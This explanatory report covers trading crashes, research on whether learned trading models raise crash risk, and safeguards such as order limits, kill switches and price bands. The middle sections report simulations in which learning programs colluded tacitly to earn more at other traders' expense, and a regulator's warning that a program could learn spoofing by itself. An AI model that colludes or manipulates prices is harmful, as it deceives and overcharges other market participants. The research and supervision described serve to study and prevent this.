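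A 2015 joint staff report by five American authorities found no single cause. Weak economic data had already unsettled the market that morning, and the number of standing orders had fallen sharply. Firms that trade automatically with their own money did more than half of the trading. They kept trading during the swing, while banks that deal in Treasuries widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or briefly withdrew offers.

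The Treasury swing helps in judging the Flash Crash because it involved no order like the fund's 75,000 contracts. It suggests that fast programs in a thin market can cause a violent price move without one large, careless order. Prices recovered within minutes, and the lasting damage was small.

### Automatic liquidations in October 2025

In the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025, the selling came from the exchanges' own software. Many crypto traders borrow to enlarge their bets. Someone who puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 can hold $10,000 of bitcoin, and a 10% fall wipes out the $1,000. To protect the lender, the exchange automatically sells the bitcoin shortly before that point, which is called a liquidation.

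Liquidations can set off more liquidations. A 5% fall wipes out a trader who has borrowed 19 times their own money. If the forced sales of such traders push the price down another 5%, they wipe out those who borrowed nine times their own money, and so on. Stop-loss orders work in a similar way in share markets, but traders choose the price that triggers them, whereas the exchange's rule decides when a liquidation happens. The trader can prevent a liquidation only by adding money in time.

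The crash began after President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell roughly 14%, from about $122,000 to under $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. CoinGlass, which tracks crypto trading, counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting over 1.6 million traders. The tariff news gave people a reason to sell, so the software caused only part of the fall, but it forced sales at prices that many owners would have refused.

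A local price error added to the losses on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. USDe, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while trading close to a dollar elsewhere. Some traders had put up USDe as security for their loans. Binance's software valued it at the exchange's own collapsed price, which left these traders with too little security, and liquidated their positions. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. As with the E-mini and SPY in 2010, the price in one market had diverged from the price of nearly the same asset elsewhere, and a program that used only one of those prices kept acting on it.

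## Does machine learning make market crashes more likely?

Machine learning could make market crashes more likely, but no investigation has shown that it has caused one. The concern comes from reasoning about how learned models might behave together and from simulations in which they behave badly. It has not been fully tested in real markets, because most trading firms use learned models for forecasts and leave the final decision to conventional software.

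### What firms let learned models do

FMSB reported in February 2026 that no AI yet traded without human supervision in wholesale markets, where banks, funds and dealers trade with one another. Learned models can still affect prices and orders, as in one of its illustrative cases, where a currency dealer uses a language model to turn news and analysts' reports into a signal of market mood. The language model is too slow to set prices, so its signal first passes through several other models. Software trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) then adjusts the dealer's prices and decides how to place orders. Fixed limits on price and size apply before any order goes out.

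FMSB drew on discussions with its own members, who run such systems and would bear the cost of new rules. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports similar findings from the Bank's own conversations with high-frequency traders and hedge funds. These firms use decision trees and neural networks mainly to predict prices. They mostly place the neural networks inside rule-based systems with a human involved, though some were experimenting with networks that would trade with minimal human involvement.

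In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, firms said 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The survey covered all of finance, including customer support and fraud detection, so the shares for trading may be quite different. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, found in 2023 that machine learning was already widespread in algorithmic trading, according to its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). Dutch asset managers use AI mostly to collect and analyse information, but the AFM expects more of them to use it in trading strategies (*AI in the Dutch asset management sector*, 2026).

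*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a European Central Bank research bulletin by Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti, puts trading based on machine learning much higher, at 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. The number comes from another report and is close to common estimates for algorithmic trading of every kind. It fits FMSB's account only if it counts every rule-based program that receives a forecast from a machine-learning model.

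### Similar models that sell together

Suppose 100 firms each have a 10% chance of selling heavily on any given day. If they decide independently, 20 or more of them sell on only about one day in 500. If they all run the same model on the same data, all 100 sell together on about one day in ten.

Even a weak similarity matters. The number of sellers averages 10, and its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically strays from that average, is

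√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of firms, p the chance that each one sells, and ρ the correlation between any two firms' decisions. With no correlation the result is 3. With a correlation of only 0.1 it is 9.9, and with identical decisions it is 30. More firms do not solve the problem. With 1,000 firms and a correlation of 0.1, the typical swing is still nearly 10% of them, compared with 1% if they decided independently.

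The Bank of England thinks such similarity could come from a few widely used models or data sets, or from firms separately arriving at much the same design. The problem is older than AI, since people in finance learn the same theory from the same textbooks, as Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board. Four suppliers already provide more than half of the systems that firms use to manage financial risk. Cecchetti and colleagues think AI may make this herding worse.

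The Bank's evidence on trading firms is somewhat reassuring because these firms tend to build their own models, so a flaw in one supplier's model is less likely to affect all of them. But the firms train their models on much the same price history and with much the same goal, so the models could still react in similar ways.

### Conditions missing from the training data

Machine learning models extrapolate from past data, which contains few crashes. If only one of the roughly 2,500 trading days in a decade resembled 6 May 2010, a model trained on that decade has a single example of how prices behave when buyers disappear. The Bank warns that neural networks can act unexpectedly when markets are much more volatile than in their training data, and that a firm's risk managers may not understand why a model has taken its positions.

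A hypothetical trading model might learn that sudden small price falls usually reverse, and so buy after each one. On most days its purchases would steady the price. In a crash it would keep buying until it reached its limit and then stop, removing a buyer that other traders had come to rely on. The firm might also switch it off, as many market makers paused their programs in 2010.

Cecchetti and colleagues argue that if many firms' models underestimate rare losses in the same way, the firms take on too much of the same risk and all try to get out when they discover the mistake. The argument is plausible, though human risk managers made a similar collective error about mortgage debt before 2008. Cecchetti and colleagues also think AI could help firms work through rare scenarios in advance.

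### Programs that learn to run

The ECB experiment tests whether AI investors would cause a run on an investment fund. Each investor either redeems its shares for cash or stays invested. The researchers vary the economic conditions that determine how likely the fund is to fail. In very bad conditions the fund fails whatever investors do, and in very good conditions it survives even if everyone leaves. In between, it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do.

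Some of the investors were Q-learning programs, which keep a score for each possible action. They usually pick the action with the highest score, occasionally try another, and move the chosen action's score towards the reward they receive. The other investors were language models, which received a description of the situation and reasoned about it.

All the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when conditions were so good that they had no reason to. The language models never redeemed in good conditions. In the middle range, some of them redeemed and others stayed, and the result was hard to predict.

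The Q-learning investors' behaviour comes from what psychologists and economists call the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund survives 80% of the time, and that staying pays 2 if it survives and nothing if it fails. Redeeming always pays 1. Staying is the better choice, because it pays 1.6 on average. But a program that starts with the correct score of 1.6 for staying, and moves the score halfway towards each new result, will lower it to 0.8 after one failure, below the score of 1 for redeeming. The program then keeps redeeming, and it gets no new information about staying unless it happens to try staying again.

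The language models did not learn from repeated losses, so they avoided this trap. They disagreed because they made different guesses about what the others would do, according to another language model's classification of their written reasoning. When each investor also received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the language models' guesses converged and they acted alike. The Q-learning programs ignored this information. The outcome is easier to predict when investors act alike, but a fund can still collapse if they all decide to leave.

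In the experiment, identical language models with the same instructions disagreed exactly where a run was possible. This complicates the argument about shared models, because using one model everywhere does not guarantee that everyone sells together.

The experiment is weaker evidence about trading firms, which test their programs before using them and can set limits on losses. The simulated investors learned from scratch with no one watching. Redeeming fund shares also takes longer than selling on an exchange, though a fund that faces many redemptions may have to sell its holdings quickly and push prices down.

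### Programs that learn not to compete

Learning programs can also settle into behaviour that profits them at other people's expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several Q-learning traders had private information about an asset's value. Such traders earn the most as a group if each trades modestly, because heavy trading moves the price and reveals what they know. But any one of them would gain by trading more, so competition normally leads them all to do so. The simulated traders held back and earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating or being programmed to cooperate.

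Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe two ways this happens. In markets with little random trading, the programs learn to trade modestly while the price looks normal, and to all trade aggressively for a while if it moves as though somebody has traded heavily. This removes the profit from being the first to trade heavily. With more random trading, the strategy would fail because the programs could not tell a rival's trades from random ones.

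In noisier markets, the programs all trade modestly even without a threat. Random trades by others sometimes turn a large bet into a bad loss. A program that has suffered such a loss stops making large bets, so it never learns that they are profitable on average. This is much like the hot stove effect in the ECB experiment, but the mistake makes the programs richer, whereas the investors who fled a healthy fund made themselves poorer.

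Collusion of this sort would make trading more expensive for everyone else but would not cause a crash by itself. It is relevant to crashes because the harm depends on what other firms' programs do, so a firm could test its program alone and find nothing wrong.

FMSB gives a hypothetical case closer to a crash, in which two corporate bond dealers each use a reinforcement-learning program to set prices and order sizes. If the programs have similar strategies, both may withdraw their offers at the same time. A program might also respond to the effect of its own trades as if it were news and trade faster, much as the fund's program in 2010 reacted to trading volume that its own sales had helped create.

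The AFM adds that a program could discover spoofing by itself. A program selling an asset might learn that placing buy orders first tends to raise the price. This would be an accident if the program's owner didn't know about it, but it would look the same in the order book as deliberate spoofing like Navinder Sarao's. Neither FMSB nor the AFM describes a real case.

### Evidence that automation steadies markets

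The best evidence in favour of automated trading concerns algorithms in general rather than machine learning in particular. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied a change in 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began to update its published quotes automatically, which helped algorithms react faster. The exchange introduced the change for a few shares at a time, so the researchers could compare shares that already had it with those that did not. Algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, particularly for large companies.

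Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, studied how fast traders respond when a price suddenly jumps or falls. On average, fast traders traded against the movement and absorbed other people's orders, but when several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. Fast traders therefore seem to help with a shock to one company but to be much less reliable in a market-wide shock, the kind that matters most.

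Learned models might improve on this. The AFM argues that with better forecasts, market makers are less likely to lose money to better-informed traders, so they can offer better prices and stay in the market when prices are volatile. This is reasonable, but the AFM does not measure the effect. The Bank of England adds that AI could help indebted investors manage risk, so that a price fall forces fewer of them to sell. It also cites the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, as saying that AI lets managers tailor portfolios more closely to each client, which would make investors' holdings less alike.

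Some experimental evidence also suggests that language models herd less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory herding experiments, using language models in place of human traders. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had. But when instructed to maximise profit, they did follow the crowd in cases where that was the profitable choice. A trading firm would probably give its model a similar instruction.

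### What the authorities conclude, and from what

Official bodies agree that the danger is mostly in the future. They know much more about what firms use than about what would happen if many firms used it at once.

| Source | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, April 2025 | Advanced AI could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks | Survey and talks with firms on current use; reasoning on the effects |
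| Cecchetti and colleagues, December 2025 | AI can worsen every main source of financial instability | Reasoning, with data on use from 2023 and 2024 |
| FMSB, February 2026 | Risk to the whole market "appears limited" at present | Discussions with member firms |
| AFM, April 2026 | Learned models could herd, collude or manipulate prices | Mostly reasoning, with examples from outside trading |

Cecchetti and colleagues call their list of AI's risky features speculative and incomplete, and do not estimate how large the risks are. They also note that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, because prices soon recovered and only a few institutions suffered.

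The Bank of England updated its view in its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The committee saw little evidence that firms were using advanced AI, such as complex neural networks or autonomous agents, in their main trading decisions. One important reason was that firms considered these systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk. The committee expected the danger to grow, possibly fast, as the technology improved. It also worried that firms that trade with AI agents keep the profit but do not bear the full cost of making the market more prone to sharp moves.

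The Bank of England is running simulations to see whether herding by AI agents could deepen a sell-off, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank also planned to repeat its survey of firms in 2026.

In June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that trading agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all responded to a signal in the same way (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). The Bank had long maintained that its existing rules were enough. Breeden now said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, 2026).

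### Has a learned model caused a crash yet?

The AFM's closest example comes from April 2025, when an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, then fell back when the White House denied the story. The AFM uses the episode to show how trading models that take in unverified news can all react together.

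Learned models may well have taken part, but the AFM offers no trading records showing that they did. People also read the claim, and the television channel CNBC repeated it on air. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose 9.5% that day. Traders, human or not, had therefore correctly judged that such news would raise prices sharply, and their only mistake was believing the claim. The episode was also a brief surge in prices, not a crash.

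Hand-written rules explain most of what happened at Knight, in the Flash Crash and in the crypto crash of 2025. Learned models could still have contributed unnoticed, because order records show what a program did but not whether a rule or a learned forecast led to it. An investigator who had the firm's model and the data it received that day could check by rerunning the program with a simple forecast in place of the learned one. If the orders hardly changed, the model was not the cause. None of the official reports on these events describes such a test.

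Years without a crash do not settle the question either. If a crash like the one in 2010 happens once every 15 years on average, the probability of a decade without one is about 51%. If machine learning doubled the rate, the probability would still be about 26%. Detecting the difference from crash counts alone would take many decades.

The evidence that learned models have already caused a market crash is weak, but there is a stronger case that they could. In simulations, programs have rushed to withdraw money from a healthy fund and have colluded without being told to, though the simulations were much simpler than a real market. At present, the main protection is that firms rarely let a learned model make the final decision, largely because they don't trust the models enough. The Bank of England expects that to change as the models improve.

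## What stops a faulty trading algorithm, and how well do the safeguards work?

Most safeguards in trading work the same way whether a person wrote a program's rules or the program learned them from data. For example, a limit might reject any order above $1 million, whatever the program's reason for sending it. Firms can therefore limit the damage from software they do not fully understand, but such a limit treats foolish and sensible trades of the same size alike. Firms also test their programs, and exchanges can pause trading in one share or the whole market.

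### Testing and staged release

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets the most detailed legal duties, and Britain still applies it. A firm must test a new or substantially changed algorithm away from the live market, and somebody appointed by senior management must authorise its release. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in a stressed market. A designated person must also review any material change to the live system beforehand. That review alone might not have saved Knight Capital in 2012, because the critical mistake came later, when a technician failed to update one of eight servers.

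A simulation typically replays recorded market data and estimates which of the algorithm's orders would have found a buyer or seller. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms that trade with their own money. The better firms simulated periods of market stress and added new periods as they occurred. Others seemed to test only a narrow range of conditions, and firms that used vendors' algorithms relied on the vendors' tests.

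Recorded prices also do not react to the algorithm's orders. In a simple replay, a program can sell 100,000 shares without moving the price, so the test would miss a program that sells faster in response to its own sales, as the fund's may have done in the Flash Crash. A simulator can estimate each order's effect on the price, but that estimate is least reliable when buyers are scarce.

After simulation, firms release an algorithm in stages. RTS 6 requires them to set limits in advance on the number of products and trading venues it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and its positions. The FCA found that firms sent small pilot trades and examined them closely. Many also fully reviewed an algorithm before using it in a new market, even if it had run for years in another. A pilot is good at exposing a wrong price or a misread message, but it cannot reveal a fault that appears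 only when the algorithm trades enough to move the market.

### Limits on every order

RTS 6 requires firms to check every order before it reaches an exchange, using several kinds of limit:

- A price collar blocks an order priced too far from a set range.
- Limits on value and volume block an order that is unusually large.
- A message limit stops a program from flooding an exchange with new, changed or cancelled orders.
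- A throttle switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person switches it on again.
- Market and credit limits cap the firm's total risk.

American brokers have a similar duty under the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with access to an exchange to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must also reject orders that exceed reasonable limits on price or size or that look like duplicates. It sets these thresholds and limits itself, but it must keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule was already in force when Knight's router ran out of control, and the SEC found that Knight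 had broken it.

In 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, reviewed firms' limits in response to the 2022 crash set off by Citigroup's mistaken order. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how it expects firms to meet their existing duties. A hard block is a limit that traders cannot override, even by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones, while a soft block only warns them. Citigroup's trader had dismissed hundreds of warnings without scrolling through them. ESMA recommends requiring some work to dismiss a warning, such as entering the order again.

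ESMA also expects firms to limit the total that a program sends for each customer order. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the program sends orders for 100 each. A limit on the size of a single order would let every one through, but a limit on the total would block the eleventh. Such a check could have stopped Knight's loop almost at once, provided it ran separately from the router, whose own counter had failed.

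A limit has to be close enough to normal trading to catch an error. If a firm's largest usual order is $200,000 and its limit is $50 million, an order of that size with two extra zeros would be $20 million and would pass. A limit of $1 million would stop it, but would also delay genuine orders above that amount. RTS 6 allows a firm to release a blocked order in exceptional cases, if its risk managers check it and a designated person authorises it.

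### Live monitoring and the kill switch

Under RTS 6, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must watch it in real time, and the firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have grown by $12.5 million in those five seconds and by another $150 million if staff had taken a minute to respond. Firms therefore have to rely mainly on automatic limits to stop a faulty algorithm.

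A firm must also have a kill switch. Under ESMA's guidance, a single decision should be enough to withdraw all or any subset of the firm's unexecuted orders. To use the switch selectively, staff must know which algorithm sent each order, and RTS 6 requires firms to be able to identify it. Without that information, staff have to shut down everything or guess. Knight's staff guessed wrong when they removed working code from seven servers.

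A kill switch does not undo trades, so the firm still owns whatever its program has bought. Selling it quickly can push the price down further. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to plan how they will manage leftover positions and shut down without disrupting the market. Those plans are harder to carry out when many firms stop at once, as market makers did in 2010.

### What inspectors have found

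All ten firms in the FCA's review had adequate checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Most weaknesses were in oversight. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff did not understand how the limits worked. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, discloses that the regulator used attestations (formal commitments to fix problems) with two firms. The review relied on documents, data and meetings, so it is better evidence that the checks exist than that they would stop a fault.

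Evidence from the United States is less favourable. *Market Access Rule*, a summary of examination findings by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes firms that set limits at unreasonable levels for their business or left some types of order out of their price checks. Some firms also lacked adequate rules for changing limits during the day and returning them to normal afterwards. FINRA does not report how common these faults are.

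None of these regulators reports how many faulty orders the limits stopped or missed, which we would need to know to judge how well the limits work. ESMA now expects firms to count how often each limit takes effect, but that count would include sensible orders that happened to be large. Someone would have to review the blocked orders to identify the faulty ones.

### Price bands on single shares

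If a faulty order does reach an American exchange, a price band limits how far it can move a share's price. The limit up-limit down (LULD) Plan sets the band around a reference price, usually the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. The band for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

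For a large company's share with a reference price of $100, the band runs from $95 to $105, and no trade should happen outside it. If heavy selling brings the lowest offer down to $95, trading continues only if buyers take all the offers at that price, or sellers cancel them, within 15 seconds. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause on every exchange, which it can extend by another five minutes. The pause gives buyers time to notice that the share is cheap. With such a band, Accenture's shares could not have traded at one cent in 2010.

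The reference price follows the market, so the bands catch sudden falls but not steady ones. If a share falls by 1% a minute, its average price over the past five minutes is about 2.5% above its current price. The system updates the reference price only when it would change by at least 1%, which can widen the gap to about 3.5%. That is still inside the band, so the share could lose 45% in an hour without a trading pause.

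In its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the LULD Operating Committee, the group of exchanges that runs the system, counted 97,195 cases in which a share reached the limit. Only 11% became pauses, because in the rest the offers cleared within 15 seconds. There were 10,763 pauses, or about 43 a day, 22.5% more than in 2024. The committee's daily averages imply only roughly 100 pauses in the year across about 1,000 large companies.

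The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. Its counts show that most squeezes were very brief, but not whether the pauses led to better prices or only delayed justified moves. To find out, researchers could compare shares that narrowly triggered a pause with shares that narrowly avoided one.

The bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Overnight bands, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., are due to start on 6 December 2026, as exchanges begin trading around the clock on weekdays. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the overnight bands will be 20% wide and stay fixed until morning. Trading will not pause automatically when a price reaches a band, but a share's main exchange can halt trading in it for the rest of the night. There will still be no bands in the early morning, when many companies publish results,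 so that prices can adjust to the news.

### The bands' first big test: 24 August 2015

Shares fell steeply when US markets opened on 24 August 2015, after several days of losses around the world. The fund manager BlackRock called the day the first true opportunity to assess the safeguards introduced after the Flash Crash (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015, *US Equity Market Structure*). It thought the market worked for most of the day, but that many shares and funds had abnormal price moves in the first hour.

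The trouble centred on exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they need reliable prices for both. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the shares the funds held had not started trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of safeguards meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off.

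Some funds then fell much further than their holdings. One of the largest funds that track the S&P 500 briefly dropped about 26%, while SPY, which tracks the same index, fell about 8%. Trading paused 1,278 times that morning, about 30 times the daily average in 2025. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three per product. A single pause often failed to bring prices back into line.

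The bands could also slow a recovery. If a fund's holdings were worth $95 a share but the fund reopened at $75, a 10% band would stop its rise at $82.50 and could trigger another pause. During a pause, arbitrageurs could not trade the fund to push its price back up.

The delayed openings do not fully explain the volatility, because QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, was also extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. And 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. The bands may have prevented worse trades, but the delays and pauses show how a safeguard on one product can cut off information that traders need to price another.

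### Market-wide halts and March 2020

American exchanges also halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below its previous close before 3:25 p.m., and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the Flash Crash did not quite reach.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
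|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

A halt is meant to give people time to take in the news and find buyers, not to hold up prices that should fall. The index closed below the halt threshold on three of the four days, but investors had good reason to sell, so those closes do not show that the halts failed. Trading resumed each time, and the index never fell 13%. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. But the exchanges were judging their own system, four halts in one crisis are not much evidence, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved without them.

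### Can a halt cause the selling it is meant to stop?

Suppose the market is down 6.5% and an investor wants to sell today. If the fall reaches 7%, trading halts for 15 minutes and the investor may then get a lower price, so it is safer to sell now. If enough people reason this way, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best-known example comes from China, which introduced market-wide halts in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On 7 January the market reached the first threshold within minutes of opening and the second almost as soon as trading resumed. The session lasted less than half an hour, and regulators dropped the scheme after four trading days. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. The American thresholds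 are further apart, which weakens the incentive to rush. But worries about China's economy and currency were also driving prices down, so we cannot tell how much of the fall the halts caused.

Studies disagree about whether price limits on single shares pull prices toward them. Cho, Russell and colleagues found in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003) that prices on Taiwan's exchange accelerated as they approached the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. Abad and Pascual found no such pull in Spain in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007). The difference may be that reaching the limit in Spain started a short auction, so sellers could still expect to trade soon. The American halts of March 2020 provide little evidence either way, because three of them came within six minutes of the opening and left hardly any earlier trading to study.

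### Cancelled trades and markets without common halts

Exchanges can also cancel trades at prices that are clearly wrong. This protects the firm that made the mistake at the expense of whoever traded with it, who may already have sold the shares on. Market makers withdrew in 2010 partly because they didn't know which trades would stand. The rules are now more predictable, because American exchanges generally let a trade stand if its price was inside the band. But cancellation does little for a firm whose program trades badly at ordinary prices. After Knight's accident, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the loss on the rest.

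In the EU, each trading venue runs its own safeguards. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a venue to limit how many orders each member sends per second, to check orders before accepting them and to have a mechanism for managing volatility. But a pause on one exchange does not automatically stop trading in the same share on another.

Crypto exchanges have no shared mechanism for halting trading. In the crash of October 2025, Binance's software made forced sales after the price of the dollar-pegged token USDe collapsed on Binance. Checking that price against other exchanges' prices could have stopped those sales. A pause on Binance alone might have been less effective, because sellers could have moved to other exchanges, as they did when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in 2010.

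### What the safeguards miss

An exchange has data only on the orders it receives, so a firm can stay within the limits on every exchange and still build up a dangerous total. Firms are supposed to add up their own trading, but FINRA found that some relied on separate control systems and did not consider a customer's activity across venues. American regulators have a combined record of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Firms report to it the next day, so it helps investigators reconstruct an accident but cannot stop one. In March, the SEC (2026) approved an amendment that lets the record's operators delete data older than three years and relaxes processing deadlines, to save $50 million to $70 million a year.

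The limits also do not test whether a learned strategy is sound. The EU's AI Act does not currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, so its strictest checks do not apply to them and supervisors depend mainly on older trading rules. ESMA treats retraining a model as a material change that calls for new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one. If a nightly update made a model's orders 1% bigger each time, they would double in 70 nights, and a firm that compared each version only with the previous one might never notice. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one would reveal the change.

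The Dutch regulator, the AFM, has begun to apply these expectations by telling firms to cover machine learning in this year's annual self-assessments, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). FMSB thinks checking a model's outputs is more practical than explaining its reasoning. A firm can confirm that the same inputs produce the same forecast, then compare the forecast with what prices did. This works well for a model that only predicts. FMSB accepts that a program that sets its own prices and order sizes would be harder to test under the existing rules, and that the risk would grow if firms put AI in charge of the limits.

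Even perfect controls at every firm would not stop many sensible programs from selling at the same time. If 100 firms each have a limit of $50 million and all sell up to it, they sell $5 billion without breaking a rule, more than the $4.1 billion sale that preceded the Flash Crash. The stress tests in RTS 6 do not address this, because they check only whether a firm's own systems can process twice the highest number of messages and trades from the past six months.

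A market-wide test would have to include the firms' reactions to one another. The Bank of England ran an exercise of this kind in 2023 and 2024, in which about 50 banks, funds and other institutions described how they would respond to the same market shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect of their responses and asked them to respond again. The exercise covered institutions' decisions over several days, so it did not test how trading programs behave over several seconds. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have proposed that regulators use their own AI systems to query firms' AI directly and find out how it would respond to stress.

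The main practical obstacle to outside testing is that firms guard their trading models closely. A regulator could run a simulated exchange and let firms connect their programs to it without handing over the code. By observing the orders, the regulator could find out whether programs that passed their tests separately still behaved well together. Firms would have to connect the versions they actually use, and the regulator would need to repeat the test as the models changed.
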